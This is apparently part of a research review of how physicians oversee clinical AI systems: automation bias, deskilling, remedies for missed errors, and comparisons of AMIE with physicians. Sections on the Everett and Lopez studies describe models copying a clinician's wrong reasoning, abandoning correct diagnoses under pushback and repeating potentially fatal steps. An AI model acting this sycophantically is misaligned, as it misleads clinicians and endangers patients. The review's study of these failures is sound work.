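The study also bears on the dispute over automation bias. Physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the decisions where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice at almost the same rate. If they had always deferred to the machine, they would have adopted nearly all of its correct advice and resisted almost none of its errors. Chanda and colleagues therefore describe the reliance as selective, though poorly calibrated.

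### How many errors got through

The four studies measured different things, but each allows a rough estimate of how often a wrong model output stayed out of the clinician's final answer, note or message.

| Study | What the clinician did | Wrong outputs | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Edited and sent drafted replies | 4 drafts for each of 20 physicians | About 33% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answered, then saw the model's answer | 92 of 736 | 34% |
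| Agweyu and colleagues, records | Wrote a note, then asked for advice | 115 of 1,469 | 42% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosed with optional advice | 3 cases for each of 22 physicians | Roughly 54–62% |

The figure for Chanda and colleagues counts every decision in which CORA was wrong. In 48 of these, the physician had started with the right answer, and in 31 of the 48 the physician also ended with it. In the other 44, the physician had started with a wrong answer too, and none reached the right one. These shared errors suggest that even careful review does not remove mistakes the reviewer would have made alone.

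Physicians did best in the study that gave them the most time. Physicians in Qazi's study had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while Chanda and colleagues expected their whole session of 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes. But the studies also differed in the patients' problems, the kinds of error and the physicians' training, so the table is weak evidence that time explains the difference. It is better evidence against assuming that a qualified clinician will stop nearly all of a model's mistakes. A better model will make fewer errors, but nothing in these studies suggests that reviewers would stop a larger share of them.

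### Why errors get through

A reviewer can miss an error by not looking for it, or can notice a conflict with the model and defer to it. These two failures have different explanations. The physicians in Biro's study who sent flawed drafts unchanged probably weren't looking for errors. The physicians in Chanda's study had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they must have noticed the conflict and deferred.

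#### Errors are rare

People become less attentive when they watch for something that seldom happens, an effect called vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suggest that it affected their physicians, because most of the drafts were sound. They add that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. Improving a chatbot could therefore make physicians review its drafts less carefully. If a model makes a serious error in one draft out of 50, a physician who reviews 25 drafts a day will see one about every other day, get little practice at finding errors, and may never hear about the ones they missed.

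The argument is plausible, but these studies do not test it, because none compared reviewers who saw many errors with reviewers who saw few. Four of Biro's 18 drafts contained errors, which is a high rate for a service in use, and 18 messages may be too few for anyone's attention to fade. If fading attention is the main cause of misses, they should be more common in practice than in the simulation, but the simulation may be a fair guide if the cause is something else, such as the way the drafts read.

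#### Checking takes time

A physician who checks a draft properly has to read both the draft and the patient's own words. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, 20 notes would take an hour and a half. Correcting bad drafts takes more time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system.

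Biro and colleagues attribute the missed errors partly to burnout and heavy workload. They worry that overextended physicians will adopt any tool that seems likely to lighten their workload, whatever the risk. Tired physicians also have a practical reason not to look too hard, since each error they find means more work before the next patient. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because Qazi's physicians had far longer per case than most clinics allow, and the flawed suggestions still lowered their scores.

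#### The text looks right

Errors in a language model's output are often well written, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". A wrong diagnosis in a well-organised paragraph may not prompt a second look the way a clumsy note does. Once physicians have read a plausible answer, they may also assume they would have reached it themselves, or stop thinking of alternatives. Medical Economics lists both among the possible explanations for the errors physicians missed in Biro's study.

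Omissions are especially hard to see, as *For the record* also notes. Two of Biro's four errors, the unrecognised blood clot and the child's ketoacidosis, were omissions. In the Kenyan clinics, 37 of the harmful replies left out a critical possible diagnosis. By contrast, many of the model's confabulations there were easy to spot. In one, it read "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Clinicians who catch errors like that may come to feel they are catching most errors.

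Review can work very well when mistakes are easy to spot and the reviewer knows what happened. *For the record* cites a study of notes from speech-recognition software in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a clinician who dictated the note or saw the patient can remember what the note should say. A physician reviewing a chatbot's interview has neither advantage, because the model's mistakes are plausible and the physician has never met the patient.

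#### The reviewer may not know either

Physicians miss some errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases in thinking do. A physician who doesn't know the current vaccination schedule will approve outdated advice no matter how carefully they read it. Many of the 44 shared errors in Chanda's study were probably of this type, since those physicians had been wrong before the model could mislead them.

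Sánchez's assessment of the whole field is cautious. Trials in which readers used AI to examine mammograms or colonoscopy images show clear gains in detection, though mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But Sánchez classes the evidence that reliance on AI impairs clinicians as a signal, because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses. The same is true of the studies here, which consistently show that clinicians miss many errors but don't establish how much of the problem comes from the AI.

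### Loss of skill

Physicians who rely on AI for long enough might also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021.

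Budzyń's team looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the second period.

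Zhou points out that the study compared two periods and was not a trial, and that the patients before and after may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, but this should have raised the detection rate. The decline did not extend to the most important findings. Advanced adenomas were about as common in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, though both numbers are too small to be reassuring.

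A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

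| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group performed significantly differently once the software was removed. The less experienced doctors found more while using it, but it is unclear whether they kept that gain. For the experienced doctors, the data were compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of a finding to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely among them, but a smaller one is possible.

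The Norwegian study has the stronger design, because the researchers planned it in advance and compared each doctor with their own earlier work. One weakness is that three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies used different software and different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Given both results, loss of skill remains possible and might depend on how long and how heavily doctors use the AI.

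The colonoscopy studies are only an analogy for oversight of a chatbot, because spotting a growth on a screen is a visual skill, while a reviewing physician has to notice that a question was never asked. Physicians who spend years reading AI-written histories and take few of their own might get worse at this, but neither colonoscopy study tested that. Loss of skill cannot explain the misses in Qazi's or Biro's studies, which exposed physicians to the errors only briefly. The concern is for future reviewers, particularly young physicians who may never take enough histories to know what a good one contains.

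### How well closer supervision works for people

Any judgement about physicians as reviewers of AI depends on how well they supervise people. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this at a large US teaching hospital. Twenty-two attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for the patients, each supervised teams of residents in two ways. Under standard supervision, the attending was available but did not join the residents' work rounds. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the rounds for patients already in hospital.

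The trial lasted nine months and covered 1,259 patients over 5,772 patient-days, according to Physician's Weekly (2018). Closer supervision did not significantly reduce medical errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Closer supervision of resident physicians doesn't curb medical errors, study finds* reports that under closer supervision, interns, the most junior residents, spoke less on rounds, and residents felt less autonomous.

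The trial doesn't show that supervision is worthless, because it compared more supervision with less, and the teams with less could still call a senior doctor. The patients also had a diagnosis and a plan before these rounds, so the most consequential decisions may already have been made. But hospitals generally assume that closer supervision by a senior doctor catches more mistakes, and the trial did not confirm this, even though the attending physicians could see the patients, question the residents and change the plan on the spot. A physician who reviews a chatbot's draft usually has fewer ways to find out that something is wrong.

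## What makes physician review more effective?

More ordinary supervision did not clearly reduce residents' errors, and it may not do much for physicians who review a chatbot either. Researchers have therefore tried to change how the review works. Some warn the physician about doubtful cases, or change whether the physician or the model commits to an answer first. Others study what happens when a reviewer corrects the model, or have the model check the clinician instead.

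Physicians probably need help finding the particular draft that is wrong, because general warnings about AI are unlikely to be enough. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes an older experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians wrong diagnostic advice. The physicians' accuracy fell whether the advice supposedly came from an AI system or from a radiologist. In the Pakistani trial of planted errors, a 20-hour course on language models did not fully protect the physicians.

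### Warnings about doubtful cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran that trial, then tested this kind of help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They asked 72 physicians, all with some training in using language models, to work through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. The researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

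A control group saw only the suggestions, while the other physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's overall accuracy on benchmarks, meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for the specific case, both based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. Physicians cannot examine every suggestion equally closely, so the light is meant to direct their attention to the ones most likely to be wrong.

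Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound suggestions, they raised scores by about 15 points in the cases with flawed ones. In the earlier trial, flawed suggestions lowered scores by 14.0 points across all six cases, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss. This comparison is loose because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

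The result is promising, but the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial also cannot show whether the traffic light was responsible for the effect. The conditions were also well suited to a warning system.

Half of the suggestions contained errors, so a warning was likely to be correct. Suppose a hypothetical system flags 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of sound ones. Nearly nine in ten of its warnings are correct when half of the drafts are wrong, but only about one in seven is correct when one draft in 50 is wrong. Physicians may then learn to ignore the warnings. Any warning system has this problem when errors are rare.

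The errors were also inserted by researchers, and other models may easily spot such errors because they would not have made them. Other models are more likely to share a chatbot's own mistakes, particularly when the patient never mentioned the crucial fact, since they lack it too. If they do share the mistake, a green light would make the physician less careful in reviewing a draft that contains an error.

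Each case needs only three more model calls and a place on the screen to show the result. Developers could add this to a review screen like Google's without changing anything else, and test it there on the chatbot's own errors.

### Who answers first

A physician who reads the model's answer before thinking about the case may anchor on it. Having the physician answer first could prevent this, but the model may then anchor on the physician's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and a customised GPT-4 system. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

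In the model-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system, read its differential diagnosis and proposed next steps, and then wrote their own. In the physician-first group, they worked out an answer with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answer into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answer. In both groups, the system could also show where the physician's and the model's answers agreed and differed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

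Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% when the model answered after they did, and 85% when it answered before they did. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who got the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who got it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that would affect a patient most directly.

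Everett and colleagues' trial does not show that physicians catch more errors when the model goes first. The model alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so a physician who simply deferred to it would have done well. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model's answer is more persuasive when physicians see it before forming their own. That would raise scores with a good model but lower them whenever the model is wrong. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot measure how much wrong answers would lower scores. When physicians answered first, seeing the model's answer afterward lowered their scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases (8%) and raised them in 52.

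#### When the model copies the physician

Who answered first also affected the model. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, and Everett and colleagues checked whether it did so in a random sample of 29 cases from each group. When the physician answered first, the list from the model's own analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model answered first, its list included all three of the diagnoses a physician had proposed for the same case in 3% of cases (1 of 29). Complete overlap in the proposed next steps was also more common when the physician answered first (52% against 24%).

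A physician who sees such a list may believe that a second opinion has confirmed the diagnosis, when the model has partly copied it from the physician. If the physician's first idea was wrong, the list may then seem to support the error.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in simulations without physician participants. They tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving the models either an expert's reasoning about the case or that of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis.

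Expert reasoning raised the share of the models' lists that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points on average. Some of this gain came from copying, because the expert's own list contained the answer. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. The loss ranged from almost none for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

The misleading clinicians also recommended harmful next steps, which expert raters had graded by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Everett's system used a GPT-4 model, so the 48% probably overstates how much a current model would copy, but the newer models that Lopez and colleagues tested still copied some of the clinicians' errors.

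The easiest way they tried to reduce the copying was to add a sentence to the physician's input saying that the physician was not confident in the reasoning. In GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the correct diagnoses that misleading reasoning had pushed off the list, and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. The models also repeated fewer harmful steps, although the added sentence was less reliable for the most dangerous ones.

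A method that takes more computation was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average across the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%. It kept about 73% of the helpful steps and removed the rest.

#### Separating the two judgements

Software can keep the physician and the model from anchoring on each other's diagnoses by having the model analyse the case alone and hiding its result until the physician has recorded a diagnosis. The study of sycophancy in oral radiology proposes something similar, but only as an idea for further research.

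Recording an answer before seeing the model's would not stop physicians from changing a correct answer afterwards. In Chanda's dermatology study, physicians chose an answer first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. Recording an answer first does at least show the physician that there is a disagreement to resolve.

The main drawback of having physicians diagnose first is the extra time it takes. In Everett's study, physicians took about ten and a half minutes per case when the model went first and about eleven and a half when the physicians went first. The difference grew to 92 seconds, and became statistically significant, after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. In Google's trial, reviewing physicians saved time by starting from a finished draft. They would lose some of that saving if they had to read the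 transcript and commit to a diagnosis first. A clinic might therefore ask for an independent diagnosis only in a random sample of cases, or in cases with a warning.

### What the physician writes back

A physician who disagrees with a model can say so and let it try again, but models respond differently. In Lopez's simulations, GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for it, but gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering rarely gave up a correct diagnosis (6–7%), but they accepted a correct argument only 26–28% of the time. Physicians therefore cannot rely on these models' agreement or refusal to tell who is right.

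The content of the feedback matters too. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* with an audit procedure called ClinTraj. It covers 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from a US hospital database and 108 teaching cases. The AI systems had to keep making decisions as new information arrived, like a chatbot that follows a patient over several days.

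#### Checkpoints and harm ratings

ClinTraj divides each case into checkpoints. At the first, on admission, the system receives only what clinicians could have known at that point and proposes diagnoses, tests, treatment and where the patient should be cared for. For the hospital cases, each later day with new results adds a checkpoint, placed after the results arrive and before the clinicians act on them. The system never receives the clinicians' assessments or results for tests that nobody performed.

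At each checkpoint, raters score the decision's potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (a credible risk of death, permanent disability or irreversible injury). Level 2 covers clinically significant harm, such as a delayed diagnosis or a complication that needs treatment. A decision gets the score of its most harmful element, including omissions, and counts as potentially unsafe at level 2 or above. Raters separately score whether the decision was medically defensible, since an unnecessary blood test may be poor medicine without being dangerous.

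A language model scored every decision, and three people with clinical backgrounds scored each decision in a sample. Senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The main results use these human scores. In 55.2% of the Chinese hospital cases where a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it had made at least one potentially unsafe decision along the way. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

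#### Rejecting and correcting

Chen and colleagues tested feedback by returning to the first error in a case and rerunning the next two checkpoints from the same starting point with different responses to the error. One response contained only a rejection of the decision and an instruction to reconsider. Another explained the problem, gave the corrected action and the reason for it, and listed acceptable next steps. The raters judged 150 of these errors without knowing which response the system had received.

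| Outcome | Rejection only | Specific correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone and the next decision defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe element within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A specific correction fixed about three times as many errors as a bare rejection. The correction worked just as well when written in ordinary prose (72.6%), so the reviewer does not need a special form. The bare rejection probably fixed so few errors because it gave the system no information about what was wrong.

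But corrected systems also produced new unsafe elements 10.5 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept relying on a correction after new results had made it out of date. As support, they report that claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe elements after a correction and 13% after a rejection. If each affected case had one new unsafe element, such claims would account for only about a third of the difference. The rest might arise because a system that changes its plan has more opportunities to make a new mistake, but the audit does not establish this.

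Overall, the specific correction was still better. In 39.6% of cases, it fixed the error and led to a defensible decision, and no new unsafe element appeared afterward. A bare rejection removed the original error in only 24.8% of cases, so it could not have achieved all three outcomes more often than that.

The size of the benefit in a clinic is uncertain, because a language model wrote the corrections from descriptions of errors that another model had already identified. The figures therefore show what happens when someone has found the error and explained it well, but physicians often fail to find it. Harm ratings are also subjective. Ten raters who scored the same 50 errors agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether the potential harm was at least moderate. This should affect the comparison less than the absolute rates, because the raters judged both responses to the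 same errors.

For a service like Google's, the finding matters most when the physician asks the patient to return for another consultation. If the physician doesn't say what was missing, the chatbot may repeat the same interview. A specific instruction, such as "ask about blood in the vomit", should work better but takes longer to write. The physician also has to check the whole new draft, not just whether it answers the request.

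### Having the model check the clinician

Another option is for the clinician to make the decision and the model to look for mistakes. Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, has used this arrangement on the largest scale. Clinicians had to press a button to open its first tool, and staff used it in only about 60% of visits. Agweyu and colleagues found that the tool gave harmful advice in some visits.

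*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer version, AI Consult, which runs automatically. Each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the records system sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red is a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision.

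Penda had difficulty deciding when to run the check and what should trigger a red alert. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. In early tests, the model flagged gaps in the history so often that clinicians could not have been expected to act on every alert, so Penda made the rule more lenient. A developer who adds warnings to a chatbot's drafts would also have to balance missing errors against tiring the reviewer.

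#### Fewer errors on paper

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians checked a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The researchers estimate the tool would prevent one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The effect was larger after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

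In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes that trigger alerts, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Nearly all of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, so the independent trial that followed is an important check.

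In the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel also judged 2,000 of the records. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Notes were also more complete. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Patients did not clearly benefit, though the data are compatible with a useful benefit. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed partly because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other.

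One explanation is that the trial was too small. Most primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare outcomes such as death. Another explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care.

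#### What on-site physicians saw

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this second explanation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without following either plan, and later rated both versions without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who had not met the patients also rated a subset from the written notes.

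The academic physicians preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. After reading the model's comments, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. The workers overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful.

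The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. So, like many reviewers in earlier studies, they did little to separate good advice from bad.

The model also had to rely on the worker's notes. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. Neither a model checking a clinician nor a physician checking a chatbot can easily correct a history that leaves out an important symptom.

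The Nigerian result weakens the evidence from any study that judges care from notes, including both Penda studies, because evaluators who read only a note tend to favor a fuller one, and language models are good at making notes fuller. It does not cancel the Kenyan results, though. The Nigerian workers had less clinical training than Penda's staff, and many of the patients were outside their usual scope, so the model had a large gap to close.

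The reversed arrangement would make sense for a chatbot at the end of the review. In Google's trial, the reviewing physicians' edits lowered the diagnostic rating of 13 drafts. A second check could have the physician confirm an edit that removes a likely diagnosis or an urgent warning. No one appears to have tested this in a chatbot service.

### Explanations and cognitive forcing

Developers often hope that physicians will catch a model's errors if the model explains its reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models that interpret images. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients whose lungs were failing and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. According to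 The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians saw images showing which areas a model had relied on. A sound model with these explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The researchers also showed clinicians deliberately biased models, which relied on irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. These models caused a serious drop in accuracy, and the explanations did not help clinicians recover from it. This is discouraging because the images highlighted the irrelevant features and so contained evidence that the models were wrong.

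Explanations in words might work better, but their format matters. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026), radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, the format physicians know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. g-AMIE's notes combine features of both formats by ranking the diagnoses and giving a reason for each, and the study does not show which effect would be stronger.

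The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Chanda, for example, found that physicians gave up correct answers more often when a citation seemed to support the model. The review also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This suggests that explanations could serve the more modest purpose of making answers quicker to check. Linking each symptom in the note to the patient's own words would do this without arguing for the diagnosis.

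Cognitive forcing instead trains physicians to pause at a set point and ask, for instance, what else the illness could be. Sherbino and colleagues reported in 2014 that teaching such strategies to medical students did not reduce their diagnostic errors. The trial tested students rather than experienced reviewers and predates language models, but it gives little support to the idea that reminding physicians to think twice will help them catch errors.

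Software can also make physicians pause, for example by hiding the model's diagnosis until they have entered their own. This is a cognitive forcing function, and it doesn't rely on busy physicians remembering their training. Everett and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose title states that such functions can reduce overreliance on AI. It is still unknown whether hiding the diagnosis works for physicians who review a chatbot.

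### Ranking the remedies

This table ranks the remedies from strongest to weakest overall evidence, based on how realistic each test was and whether participants had to deal with wrong answers from a model. No remedy has strong evidence on both counts.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks the clinician | Randomised trial with 9,691 patients; better diagnoses and plans in the notes (Agweyu and colleagues) | No clear benefit to patients; on-site physicians in Nigeria saw little gain (Abaluck and colleagues) |
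| Case-specific warnings | Randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors; 7.6 points | One small trial, with errors in half of the cases |
| Specific corrections | 150 errors rated by people with clinical backgrounds; 73.6% fixed against 24.8% (Chen and colleagues) | A model wrote the corrections; more new risks |
| Separate judgements | Randomised trial with 70 physicians, plus simulations (Everett and colleagues; Lopez and colleagues) | No significant overall difference between the orders; no planted errors |
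| Explanations | Randomised study with 457 clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | Did not help when the model was biased |
| Teaching cognitive forcing | Controlled trial with medical students | No reduction in errors |

Explanations rank low even though the study was large, because they failed when it tested them against a faulty model. Separate judgements rank higher because both studies support the main reason for them, that a model should not see the physician's answer before giving its own. There is much less support for the claim that physicians catch more errors if they answer first.

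For a clinic that reviews a chatbot's drafts before release, case-specific warnings fit best because the reviewing physician's main problem is the model's mistakes, and they are easy enough to try. AI Consult has the strongest evidence, but it helps clinicians with their own decisions. Specific corrections take more of the physician's time, but a physician who has already found an error can explain it with little extra effort. The clinic should plant known errors among the drafts before and after it introduces any of these changes to measure whether reviewers catch more, since their own impressions are a poor guide.

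## What do comparisons with clinicians show about safety?

A clinic deciding how closely to review a chatbot will often start from a claim that it diagnoses as well as a physician or better, and plenty of evidence now supports such claims. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies from 2024 to 2026, and the AI scored higher than the physicians in all of them. Most of these studies used written or acted cases, and they mainly scored whether the AI and the physicians found the right answer. A clinic also needs to know what happens to patients when the chatbot is wrong.

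In most of these comparisons, researchers give the same cases, each with an agreed answer, to the system and a group of physicians, and score both. They call the system superior if its average score is significantly higher, and non-inferior if its average falls short of the physicians' by no more than a margin chosen beforehand. Headlines tend to leave out the test conditions. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's system diagnosed difficult cases at a rate "more than four times higher" than experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those physicians could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

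### AMIE's first examination

Google first tested AMIE in an OSCE in a study by Tu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from India and Canada, with a median of seven years in practice, took the same test. Each patient actor had a text chat with AMIE and another with a physician, in random order, for up to 20 minutes each. AMIE and the physician then each submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses and a management plan. Three specialists scored every case without knowing which answers came from AMIE.

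AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 78% of cases, and the physicians did so in 66%. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

The two measures on which the specialists found no significant difference, appropriate advice to escalate care and freedom from confabulation, both bear directly on safety. Tu and colleagues call AMIE non-inferior on these measures, but they report tests for a difference, and failing to find one does not show that two groups are equally safe. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), used one specialist per case instead of three and also found no significant difference in avoiding inappropriate treatment or in recommending the right follow-up.

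Google built AMIE and ran the study. The physicians had two practice sessions in an unfamiliar format, while Google had trained AMIE on thousands of simulated text consultations. AMIE's replies were much longer than the physicians', which may have made it seem more attentive and probably helped some raters guess which replies were AMIE's.

The patients were unusual too, because nearly all had a disease to find. The published version added ten scenarios to the preprint's 149. Judging by their specialties, these ten are the scenarios in which the patient had no new worrying condition, such as constipation that had already cleared up. AMIE seemed to keep its lead in them, but ten scenarios are too few to be conclusive. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that primary care consists mostly of ruling disease out. A system that is too quick to suspect disease could do well in this examination but send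 many healthy people for tests in a clinic.

The patient actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who know how to describe an illness. When Google simulated patients with different personalities and abilities, AMIE's diagnoses were worse for those with low English literacy.

The researchers also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. As scored by an automated rater, it did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the physicians. AMIE's advantage therefore came from interpreting the history, since it was no better than the physicians at taking one. A physician who reviews a transcript before the model's output is released has to interpret the history, the task at which AMIE was stronger. This kind of review also makes it difficult to ask the patient another question, although the physicians were as good as AMIE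 at that.

### Treating patients over several visits

*Nature* published a second AMIE trial in June 2026, together with the referees' reports. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AMIE could manage an illness as well as diagnose it. Actors played 100 patients, each of whom had three text visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada. This version of AMIE used a second agent that planned treatment from clinical guidelines and drug reference books. Three specialists rated each case.

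*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that specialists judged AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' plan appropriate in 72%. Nature Asia reports that AMIE matched the physicians in management reasoning overall, chose treatments and tests more precisely, and followed guidelines more closely.

The referees had doubts about the physicians' side of the comparison. One of them, a physician, read sample transcripts from two cases. In the rheumatoid arthritis case, the study physician jumped to a conclusion without asking more questions, and other physicians the referee showed the transcript to were also concerned. The physician in the other case behaved normally. Two transcripts are not enough to judge 21 physicians, but they suggest that some may have worked less carefully than they would with their own patients.

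Another referee pointed out that the guidelines came from the United Kingdom, while the physicians practised in India and Canada. A Canadian physician who followed Canadian guidance could therefore lose marks. This mismatch affects the scores for following guidelines more than the overall judgement of whether a plan was appropriate.

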